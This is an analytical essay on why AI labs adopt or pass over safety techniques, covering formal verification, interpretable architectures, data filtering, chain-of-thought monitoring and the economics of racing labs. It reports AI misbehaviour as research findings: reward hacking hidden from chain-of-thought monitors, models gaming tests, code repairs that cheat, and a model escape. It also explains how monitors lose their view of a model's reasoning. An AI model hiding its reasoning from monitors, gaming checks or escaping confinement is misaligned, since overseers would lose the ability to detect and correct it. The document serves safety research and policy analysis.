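A gatekeeper is disruptive because it affects who can stop a model from being deployed, while proof tools can fit into one stage of training or software development. The programme therefore moved from a disruptive technique to a sustaining one. But a lab's habits can't directly explain ARIA's decision, because ARIA has no commercial pipeline to protect and had hired the proposal's lead author to run the work. Labs' habits may explain part of it indirectly, because ARIA needed other organisations to accept a gatekeeper and came to doubt that they would.

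### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Software verification had been practical only for small, important programs. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. Ammann notes that verified components, seL4 among them, withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

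Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a much cheaper approach, developed with the start-up Theorem. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared code that other programs rely on. Theorem has links to the Guaranteed Safe AI movement. The movement's newsletter, *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), announced Theorem's launch as news from friends.

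The method starts from tests that developers already had. To find bugs, they often run "fuzz tests", which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and wait for a crash. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project turns such a test into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and its test into one program for a RISC-V processor, with extra checks that turn hidden memory errors into visible crashes.
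2. Software adds a mathematical description of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement to prove: the program never crashes, whatever the input.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the statement for the repaired version.

Claude might cheat when repairing code, since the easiest way to stop a program from crashing is to make it do nothing. The project therefore penalises changes to the library, rewards Claude for proving which inputs a change affects, and logs every change for auditing.

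Claude completed proofs for 239 tests in the 123 libraries and uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. A typical proof has around 600,000 lines, but people need to read almost none of it. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that language models suit this work so well because the checker rejects any invalid proof, however often a model makes things up.

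The guarantees cover only inputs under 64 megabytes and programs that do one thing at a time, on a type of processor much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. They also depend on accurate descriptions of the processor and operating system. Recent work has begun to remove some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the companies believe is the first published proof covering a complete x86 Linux program of a common type. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating system used in teaching, with about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Its methods apply to programs that do several things at once.

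The comparison with seL4 shows how much expert labour AI can save, but it makes the new proofs look a little more impressive than they are. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires. Most of the new theorems establish that a program finishes without crashing, which doesn't rule out wrong answers.

### Cheaper proofs and missing specifications

Even a proof that code "never crashes" covers less than it seems to. Lim and colleagues built an example around a library that reads data in pieces. Its fuzz test opens the input, makes one read of at most 64 bytes, and closes it. The proof for that test succeeds for every input up to 64 megabytes. But if a program opens 64 bytes of data, reads 40 of them and then tries to read another 40, the library reads 16 bytes past the end, which is a classic security hole. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't cover programs that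 read twice, even though reading twice is normal.

Lim and colleagues propose tests that cover every permitted sequence of calls to a library, and have written them for 29 libraries. These tests are harder to prove things about because the sequences can be any length and the library's state changes along the way. They conclude that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove, rather than working out how to prove it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reach the same conclusion in *The proof is in the spec*, writing from a company that sells verification. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but also long experience of the problem.

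Better specifications are at least possible for software, because engineers often have a document that defines correct behaviour. For example, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for the format. Nobody has a comparable standard for a harmless conversation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is probably the nearest thing, but it consists of explanations and judgments in ordinary language, which a proof checker can't use.

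As proofs become easier to produce, labs can still make good use of them in the software around a model. Tolmach and Klaus recount how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, but note that it doesn't establish that the toolkit is correct. Anthropic also has a project on "provable inference", where inference means running a finished model.

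Formal verification seems especially promising for preventing escapes like that of Mythos Preview, since this use doesn't require a definition of harm. A proof about the software that confines a model could rule out escapes through memory errors in that software. It would not cover a badly configured network or an employee the model persuades to help.

### The same analysis in two places

The missing specification may explain why labs don't verify models, but Facebook's experience with Infer offers a fairly clean test of how much fit with existing pipelines matters. Infer is a program that examines code without running it and reports likely bugs. It uses reasoning from formal verification, but to find bugs rather than to prove that none remain.

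At first, Infer ran every night on the entire code of Facebook's Android app. Its team assigned 20 or 30 of the problems it reported to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. O'Hearn, who worked on Infer, gives the fix rate as 0% in *Formal Reasoning*. The team then ran the same analysis on each code change when a programmer submitted it for review, and Infer's comments appeared next to those of human reviewers. Developers fixed over 70% of the problems reported this way. Facebook puts the rate for a later period at about 80%.

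The developers said that a report that arrives during review concerns code the programmer is already thinking about, while a later one interrupts other work. They added that the nightly reports often concerned old code, whose author might have moved to another project or left the company.

This wasn't a controlled experiment, since the reports differed in content as well as timing. In code review, Infer reported only problems that the new change had introduced. Still, the analysis and its rate of false alarms were much the same, and the difference in how engineers responded is far too large to be luck. Engineers can ignore an effective technique simply because its results reach them at the wrong time.

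The Anthropic and Theorem project also benefited from using tests that developers already maintained, so they didn't have to write specifications or change how they worked. Relying on those tests also caused the weakness that Lim and colleagues found, since the tests were never meant to describe everything a library should do. Writing fuller tests takes extra work, though AI can do some of it.

Labs would not repeat Infer's success by placing a model verifier at a similarly convenient point in the pipeline, such as an automatic check before release. Infer's team knew before the move that a crash was a bug and that the tool could find the causes of crashes. A verifier for a chatbot would need an equally definite fault to look for in its answers.

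## Why have labs seldom changed a model's design for the sake of safety?

A verifier has to take a finished model as it is, and nobody arranged its billions of parameters to be easy to inspect. A lab could avoid part of this difficulty by choosing a design that is easier to understand or control. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere have built small models this way, but no major lab has announced a commercial model whose architecture it chose for safety. Cost explains much of this, but it can't be the whole reason, because labs do change their designs to make models more capable.

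### What a new design costs

A lab that changes a model's architecture has to start again from pretraining. Suppose a pretraining run costs $1 billion. A safer design that needs 1.5 times the compute for the same performance would add $500 million, while an extra fine-tuning step at 2% of the cost of the run would add $20 million. The lab can drop the fine-tuning step if it fails, as OpenAI could have dropped RLHF, but it has to commit most of the $500 million before it knows whether the full-sized model works. Large costs that can't be split up are hard to budget for. If the new design is also slower to run, the lab pays more for every query.

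Labs can reduce the risk by testing a design on smaller models first. Let $L(C)$ be a model's error at predicting text after training with an amount of compute $C$. The price of the new design is the multiplier $k$ at which it catches up with the old one:

$$L_{\text{new}}(kC) = L_{\text{old}}(C)$$

Suppose three tests, each ten times as large as the one before, give values for $k$ of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The final run will be 10,000 times as large as the biggest test. If $k$ keeps rising by 0.1 with every tenfold increase, it will reach 1.7, and the design will add $700 million instead of the $300 million a lab would predict from the biggest test. The multiplier might also level off or fall. The lab could find out only by running larger tests, which cost millions of dollars each.

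Hardware also puts designs that depart from the transformer at a disadvantage. AI chips are fastest when multiplying large, full blocks of numbers, and engineers have spent years tuning software to do this for the transformer. A design that needs less arithmetic can still run more slowly if that arithmetic can't be arranged in such blocks.

### Designs that are easier to inspect

An early attempt at Anthropic kept the change very small. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the formula that decides how strongly each neuron responds:

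$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its share. If four neurons have the values 4, 1, 1 and 1, SoLU turns them into about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If all four have the value 2, each becomes 0.5. A concept that occupies a single neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while one spread over several neurons loses most of it, which pushes the network toward giving each concept its own neuron.

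*Softmax Linear Units* reports that, in blinded tests, people could say what a neuron responded to substantially more often in SoLU models than in ordinary ones, and that SoLU caused little to no loss of performance. Performance was therefore not the obstacle to adoption. But the researchers also found signs that SoLU made some concepts easier to read by hiding others more deeply, which is a serious fault in a safety technique. Interpretability researchers soon turned to sparse autoencoders, which they could train on an ordinary model after it was finished.

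OpenAI researchers later tried a much larger change. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight (the strength of a connection) is nonzero, so each neuron affects many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest weights after each training step and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

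They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could without hurting performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuits in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a quotation, for example, has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single marks from double ones, and a later part of the network copies the right type to the end.

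A second circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model get the depth wrong. The prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Because the prediction could have failed, its success is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a plausible label for a neuron would be.

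Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of the same ability, both to train and to run. At the low end, this safety tax would raise the price of the $1 billion run to $100 billion. Better software could help, but they think these networks will probably never come close to ordinary ones in efficiency, because the hardware is poorly suited to scattered zeros. They also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined one of their models and found that a substantial fraction of its nonzero weights can be understood individually. This strengthens the case that the method makes models readable, but it doesn't reduce the compute they need.

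Gao and colleagues would like to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 for study, and don't propose that labs sell them. They have also experimented with "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and an ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. If bridges worked for something like deception, a lab could keep its usual architecture and use a sparse model to study the ordinary one.

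The start-up Guide Labs is trying to sell a model designed to be readable. *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, that is meant to trace every token it writes to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. Users can also weaken or strengthen a concept without retraining the model. Guide Labs says it performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

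That would be a negative safety tax, but the other models differ from Steerling in many ways besides the concepts. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same data with and without the concepts. In June, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reported that capability and interpretability had improved together as compute grew a thousandfold. This trend is encouraging, though the leading labs' models are far larger.

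It is less clear whether the model's answers depend on the concepts. A forum comment on *Steerling-8B* describes the design as a language model whose last internal state passes through a sparse autoencoder, whose entries are pushed towards labelled concepts during training. The commenter worries that this could produce a model that looks readable but makes its real decisions elsewhere. Suppressing a concept and checking that the model can no longer use it, even indirectly, would answer part of this worry. The design is a sustaining innovation for Guide Labs, but a larger lab would need evidence good enough to justify replacing a pipeline that already works.

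### Removable knowledge and an AI without goals

Some designs aim to control what a model can do rather than explain it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve part of the network for dangerous knowledge. Training texts labelled "dangerous" can change only the weights in that part, which the researchers delete after training. Dangerous texts mislabelled as safe do less damage than with a simple data filter, because the model tends to store what it learns from them in the same part.

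They tested this on a model with 254 million parameters, using biology articles from Wikipedia as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Restoring the lost knowledge by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as it did after a leading method was used to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject. In principle, a lab could sell one version with the extra part and one without, much as Anthropic sells Mythos and Fable, and the restriction would be harder to bypass than a filter. But GPT-3 was about 700 times as large as the test model, and dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful science more than Wikipedia's categories suggest.

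Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants a more fundamental change. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and has no goals in it. One component would generate theories that could account for the data. Another would answer questions by averaging over the theories according to how probable they are. For the question of whether an action $a$ causes harm, given data $D$, that means

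$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and puts the risk of harm at 0.1%, while its rival has a probability of 10% and puts the risk at 20%. The average risk, weighted by probability, is about 2.1%. A system that used only the more probable theory would report 0.1% and might allow the action. Averaging makes the system cautious when its theories disagree.

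The 2025 proposal was a research plan without a trained model, so its cost had not been measured. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue it. Labs have an obvious reason to be reluctant, since they are competing to sell agents and a Scientist AI would not be one. The proposal does include a use that fits their pipelines much better. A Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail, in the position a classifier has now, by estimating the risk of each action another company's agent proposes and blocking those above a limit.

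### Filtering the pretraining data

Removing harmful documents before pretraining changes an early stage of the pipeline but leaves the architecture alone. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to biological threats, using models of 6.9 billion parameters. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier selected which of them to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The models also held up well against 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about biological threats. However, they could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search tool regains some of its dangerous abilities.

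Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar experiment with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering cut the model's accuracy above random guessing on harmful questions by a third, without noticeably reducing its performance on useful tasks. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for harmful subjects. The method worked better as models grew. Their largest filtered models learned medicine as slowly as if they had been trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

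On a $1 billion run, 1% is $10 million, or half the price of the fine-tuning step in the earlier example. Compute therefore can't explain why filtering has had less attention than classifiers, and timing is a better explanation. A lab must decide what to remove months before it can see what the model can do, and a mistake stays in the model. Anthropic could narrow Fable 5's biology classifier after launch, but if it had removed virology from the pretraining data, it would have had to teach the model the subject afterwards. It also couldn't have given vetted biologists the missing knowledge by turning off a classifier for them.

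OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss, the models it released for anyone to download in 2025, reusing filters it had made for GPT-4o. Users of a downloaded model can leave out a separate classifier, so OpenAI had good reason to remove dangerous material before training. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists "safety filtering" among the steps in preparing training data. That phrase could cover anything from weapons research to pornography, so outsiders can't tell from it how much dangerous knowledge Google removed.

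### Readable reasoning and the case of Astra

Labs can also protect safety by declining a design. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, because they can do only a limited amount of computation between one token and the next. This written reasoning, called the chain of thought, lets the model carry intermediate results forward and lets the lab look for signs of deception or cheating. Hashim (2026) recounts in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that OpenAI has caught misbehaviour in training this way.

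In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called monitoring a model's chain of thought an opportunity that labs could easily lose. Their co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They accept that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour, but recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) names two kinds of decision that could destroy monitorability: changes to the rewards in reinforcement learning, and architectures that let a model reason in its activations instead of in words.

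In 2025, competing labs could easily agree on preserving readable reasoning. Their models already wrote it because it made them more capable, so labs could preserve it by carrying on as before. Once a better design without readable reasoning appeared, keeping the agreement would mean giving up that design.

That seems to have happened in September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development, that GPT-6 Astra used "recurrent depth". An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once, while a model with recurrent depth passes it through some of them repeatedly. If a problem takes 12,000 steps, each depending on the last, a model with 120 layers would have to write at least 100 tokens to finish it, while one that used every layer twice could manage with 50. Real models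 don't divide the work this neatly, but more depth does reduce the need to write out intermediate steps. As Hashim points out, recurrent depth also gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper, said that if the report was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the recurrence but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This suggests that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems, though later models could have greater depth. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that Pachocki also said OpenAI is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*,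 notes that Pachocki was an author of the 2025 paper, and that under a code of practice in Europe, the reporting that paper asked for becomes a filing to the EU's AI Office.

If the report is right, OpenAI made the kind of architectural change that labs avoid when safety is the only benefit. Labs can therefore adopt a new architecture when customers will notice the improvement, as Christensen would expect. In this case the improvement also reduced safety somewhat.

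Avoiding recurrence would not have been enough to keep models monitorable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, examined two warning signs: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning looks like. Some architectural changes and better text prediction by the base model increased the first. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' output could increase the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects its models to become harder to monitor as they improve.

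The finding about prediction is the hardest to reconcile with a policy of restraint, because better prediction is the aim of pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that reasoning becomes less monitorable as prediction improves, and asks every leading lab to publish the relationship for its own models. A lab could decline a looped architecture and still gradually lose readable reasoning through improvements in prediction that no one would think of as a design choice.

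### When the reward reaches the reasoning

The second part of restraint is not to penalize what a model writes in its chain of thought during training. Such a penalty, like one on feature activations, may teach the model only to hide its cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally penalized the chain of thought when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning.

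*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of a released model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of such hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward function had no access to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty very probably caused the change. A monitor could still have found nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end of the run, but it would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. Google cites this result as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

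Anthropic has made the mistake on a larger scale and in models it released. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward signal in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had also affected Opus 4.6, in fewer than one episode in 10,000 but mostly near the end of training.

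Avoiding this would have needed no new architecture and very little compute. Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checking whether the score changes. It estimates that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting that readability had not been a top priority, whereas OpenAI seems to have kept its rewards away from the chain of thought. This suggests that labs can give a technique too little attention even when it fits their pipeline well.

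Anthropic's response took far more work than the check. In a statement that *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reproduces, the company says it works hard to avoid training on the chain of thought and traced the leak to several misconfigurations. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could cheat.

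Excluding the reasoning from the reward may not be enough either. Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less in their chains of thought than OpenAI's mainly because they sometimes think in the final answer, which Anthropic does train, and habits learned there carry over to the chain of thought.

Researchers have started to look for something a lab could add, rather than a list of things it must avoid. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of post-training that rewards reasoning according to how much it helps predict the model's own output. The stage uses no monitor, so the model has none to learn to fool. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less revealing, and it helped somewhat in ordinary models too. A lab could adopt it about as easily as another round of preference fine-tuning.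 It may work less well on a model deep enough to solve the problem without writing anything down.

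## How do incentives and budgets select techniques?

A new architecture costs a lab far more than an extra stage of post-training. A lab with a limited annual safety budget may keep funding small additions and never fund a new architecture, even if everyone who works there wants the safest possible model. Competition adds to the problem because a lab that delays can fall behind its rivals. Outsiders could push labs toward more disruptive techniques, but so far they have mostly asked for things that labs can already do.

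### Trading usefulness for safety

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a simple model of how developers choose safety techniques. A developer's safety budget is the most usefulness, such as speed, capability or money, that it will give up in return for safety. If the developer always chooses the techniques that reduce risk most for the usefulness given up, other people can make its models safer either by inventing techniques that give more safety for the same sacrifice or by persuading the developer to sacrifice more.

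Redwood Research applies the model to two kinds of developer. The first, a rushed but reasonable developer, agrees with safety researchers about the risks but can't slow down much, perhaps because a less careful rival is a year behind. It spends its budget efficiently because it wants the safety. The second cares less about the risks, but some people with influence over it care a lot. Valuable employees might threaten to quit, for instance, and the company might concede changes up to some limit. As long as those employees choose the changes, they will also spend this budget efficiently, asking for the ones that improve safety most within the limit.

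In this model, poor fit with the pipeline adds to the burden of adopting a technique. Redwood Research suggests that when a few safety staff add low-effort techniques from inside a company, the burden that matters may depend largely on what is convenient given the company's structure. The model also explains why Anthropic accepted its expensive early classifiers, because Anthropic thought the risk was serious enough to justify them. It doesn't explain Anthropic's accidental training on the chain of thought as well, because a lab that weighed burdens and benefits efficiently would have run the low-effort check that could have prevented it.

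### Four small budgets or one large one

Even a lab that spends efficiently can end up with the wrong techniques if it gets its money in small amounts. Suppose a lab can choose among three techniques with the following invented costs and benefits.

| Technique | Cost | Units of safety | Units per unit of cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, such as a better filter | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B, such as another round of preference fine-tuning | 1.5 | 8 | 5.3 |
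| C, such as a safer architecture | 12 | 40 | 3.3 |

The lab pays for A and B again every year because each new model needs them. It must pay for all of C before C does anything, but C then keeps working at no further cost.

With a budget of 3 a year, the lab buys A and B every year and gets 18 units of safety a year. It can never afford C. If the lab instead receives 12 at the start to cover the same four years, its best choice is C, which gives 40 units a year. It can't buy all three, because four years of A and B would cost 10. The yearly budget gives the lab less than half the safety, even though both budgets total 12, the lab spends each sensibly, and nobody resists change or protects a favourite project.

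The result depends on C being all or nothing. If the lab could buy C in parts, it would make progress even on a small budget, because each part would keep working in later years. An activation probe is arguably one part of interpretability, and labs did adopt probes. A new architecture has no obvious equivalent, since a half-finished one provides no protection.

The lab also can't save in this example. If it could, it might spend nothing for three years, buy C in the fourth and afford all three techniques from the fifth. Its total would overtake that of a lab that buys every year in the fifth year, by 98 units to 90, but it would have released models without protection for three years. A more careful lab could keep buying A and save 2 units a year, which would pay for C in the sixth year and put it ahead in the seventh, but few people at an AI lab plan that far ahead.

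The example also assumes that C works. If the lab thinks C has less than a 45% chance of working, its expected benefit is below 18 units, and A and B are the better choice even with 12 to spend. A lab that passes over C may therefore have a budgeting problem or a reasonable doubt about C, and you can't tell which from its spending alone.

Finally, the lab pays the full cost. If a public funder covered 9 of the 12, C would fit within a single year's budget, and the lab would choose it over A and B. This is a good argument for outside funding for the expensive early work on disruptive techniques.

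Real safety budgets are hard to observe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, though the estimate covers a single week and relies on best-effort labels. The closest thing to a large safety budget was OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the compute it had secured, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible within a year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) counts this among the signs that labs neglect catastrophic risks. The episode also suggests that a lab may find it hard to keep a four-year promise, even a public one.

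In Gan's model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous, so research done earlier protects more. In the main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety, with more of it moved early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. This favours techniques with large initial costs and lasting benefits, but Gan's model has only one kind of safety knowledge, so it can't be used to compare C with A and B.

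### The price of delay

Labs may also underspend on safety because other people would suffer much of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It adds that a lab that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the first to build human-level AI wins a large prize. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and the risk rises. Firms may race even when they expect the outcome to be bad for them. A catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway, so they might as well try to win, as the University of Chicago's *Competition may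 push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains.

In Redwood Research's model, a reasonable developer spends more on safety when it becomes more powerful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results complicate this point. They find that giving each firm more resources always brings human-level AI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk depending on the size of the market. With few competitors, the extra resources may make the race safer.

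*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative example of three labs racing. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A rule that held all three to the same slower pace would extend this to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%. Each lab races because moving faster improves its odds of winning the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the extra danger.

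A racing lab will accept a month of delay only if it removes 33 times as much danger as it would have to under the common rule. This threshold is the most useful figure for comparing techniques. An interpretability gate or a new architecture would have to meet it for every month it added. A filter that engineers build while the main model is still training adds no delay, so a racing lab can judge it on its running cost alone. Gan doesn't compare techniques this way, but the implication is fairly direct, and it would hold for a technique whose only drawback was delay.

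The ratio of 33 describes a scenario and isn't an estimate of how real labs behave. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the model would reproduce the assumed racing speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the ratio falls to about seven, which would still discourage slow techniques.

In this model, labs respond to better safety research by going faster, which offsets part of its benefit. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept their pace, but only to 66% once they speed up. Cheap, effective sustaining techniques could have the same effect if labs treat them as permission to go faster.

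Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about restraint. Their two firms risk a disaster whenever the leading AI model's capability is above a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate. The firms race when the danger is low and may either race or slow down when it is moderate. When it is high, fear of losing all future profits is enough to make them slow down. Faster safety progress makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, while secrecy about the firms' internal models makes it harder. A disruptive technique that sped up safety progress could therefore help labs slow down together, but the paper's firms cannot fund one because the rate of safety progress is outside their control.

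### Who pays for what everyone can use

A lab that develops a new safety technique may also help its rivals. Trout notes that AI research mostly produces ideas, which spread easily, and that basic research has large costs before it produces anything. Firms therefore have a reason to let someone else go first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds a similar incentive in the timing of AI releases, where some firms rush to be first while others wait to learn from their rivals' experience. A lab considering a safer architecture could likewise wait for another lab to find out whether it works at full scale.

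OpenAI developed preference fine-tuning even though rivals could copy it, as they later did. The technique improved OpenAI's product straight away, and that gain was worthwhile even if competitors soon caught up. An unproven architecture offers no such early return, so the ease of copying it matters more when a lab decides whether to develop it.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds another reason for underinvestment, in the way a lab sells its model. The lab supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. Only the firms pay when the chatbot causes trouble, perhaps by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The lab and the firms can both reduce such accidents by training the model on more safety data. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

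$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the amount of safety data the lab uses and $k$ is the amount the firm adds. The cost with a perfectly trained model is $a$, while $b$ sets the cost of accidents and $\beta$ determines how quickly more data reduces it. Because $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, the lab's general data helps a firm less than data about the firm's own business.

A safer model saves the firms money, so the lab can charge them more, but bargaining gives it only a share $\phi$ of the gain. If the firms pay by subscription and do some safety training themselves, the lab's investment, as a fraction of what would be best for the industry's total profit, is

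$$\phi^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

When $\phi$ and $\rho$ are both one half, the lab collects a quarter as much safety data as it should. The firms then make up the difference with their own data, so the chatbots are just as safe, but the industry pays more than it needed to. If the firms do no training of their own, a shortfall by the lab makes the chatbots less safe.

The model covers safety that developers can improve with more training data, as in RLHF, and leaves out catastrophic risks. These limits matter because customers can make up for a lab's neglect only with certain techniques. A travel agency can fine-tune a chatbot or add a filter, but it can't compensate if the lab underinvests in changing the chatbot's architecture or inspecting its internals before release.

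In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) considers spending on verification, which is meant to stop AI agents from using a firm's compute for things the firm didn't want, such as gaming a test. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work and the firms compete harder for employees. Wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents have more reason to game tests again. More verification therefore doesn't always leave people better off, but a small, coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can, because it reduces misuse of compute without reducing useful output.

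None of these models includes a choice between a sustaining technique and a disruptive one. Each represents safety as an amount of data, a share of compute, a rate of progress or a level of checking. The models explain why labs might spend too little on safety and why they would avoid delay, but not why a lab would prefer one technique to another that costs the same and takes the same time.

### What satisfies an outsider

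Redwood Research's model stops working when the pressure on a lab comes from people who don't share the safety researcher's beliefs. The lab then adopts whatever will satisfy those people. If its employees are angry about something they haven't thought through, it will look for the cheapest way to calm them. If outside assessors have to justify their conclusions to an audience, they will concentrate on what that audience finds convincing, and so will the lab. A legislature that requires a particular safeguard has to choose it in advance, partly based on how easily an inspector can check it.

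Suppose a lab has 1.5 left in its budget and can buy either A or B from the earlier example. A provides 10 units of safety, but an auditor can confirm only 2 of them. B provides 8, all of which the auditor can confirm. A lab that wants the most safety buys A, while a lab that wants a good audit buys B, paying 50% more for 2 fewer units of safety.

A regulator could avoid this by capping the total risk and leaving the method to the lab. Redwood Research considers such a cap implausible for AI takeover risk. It expects labs to impose risks of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that believed those figures would do something far more drastic than set a cap.

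The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is a test of what outsiders ask for. It calls for internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The controls should monitor models to keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. In December, the companies agreed to have the team and auditor in place by the end of the year and minimum internal standards by January 31, according to Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

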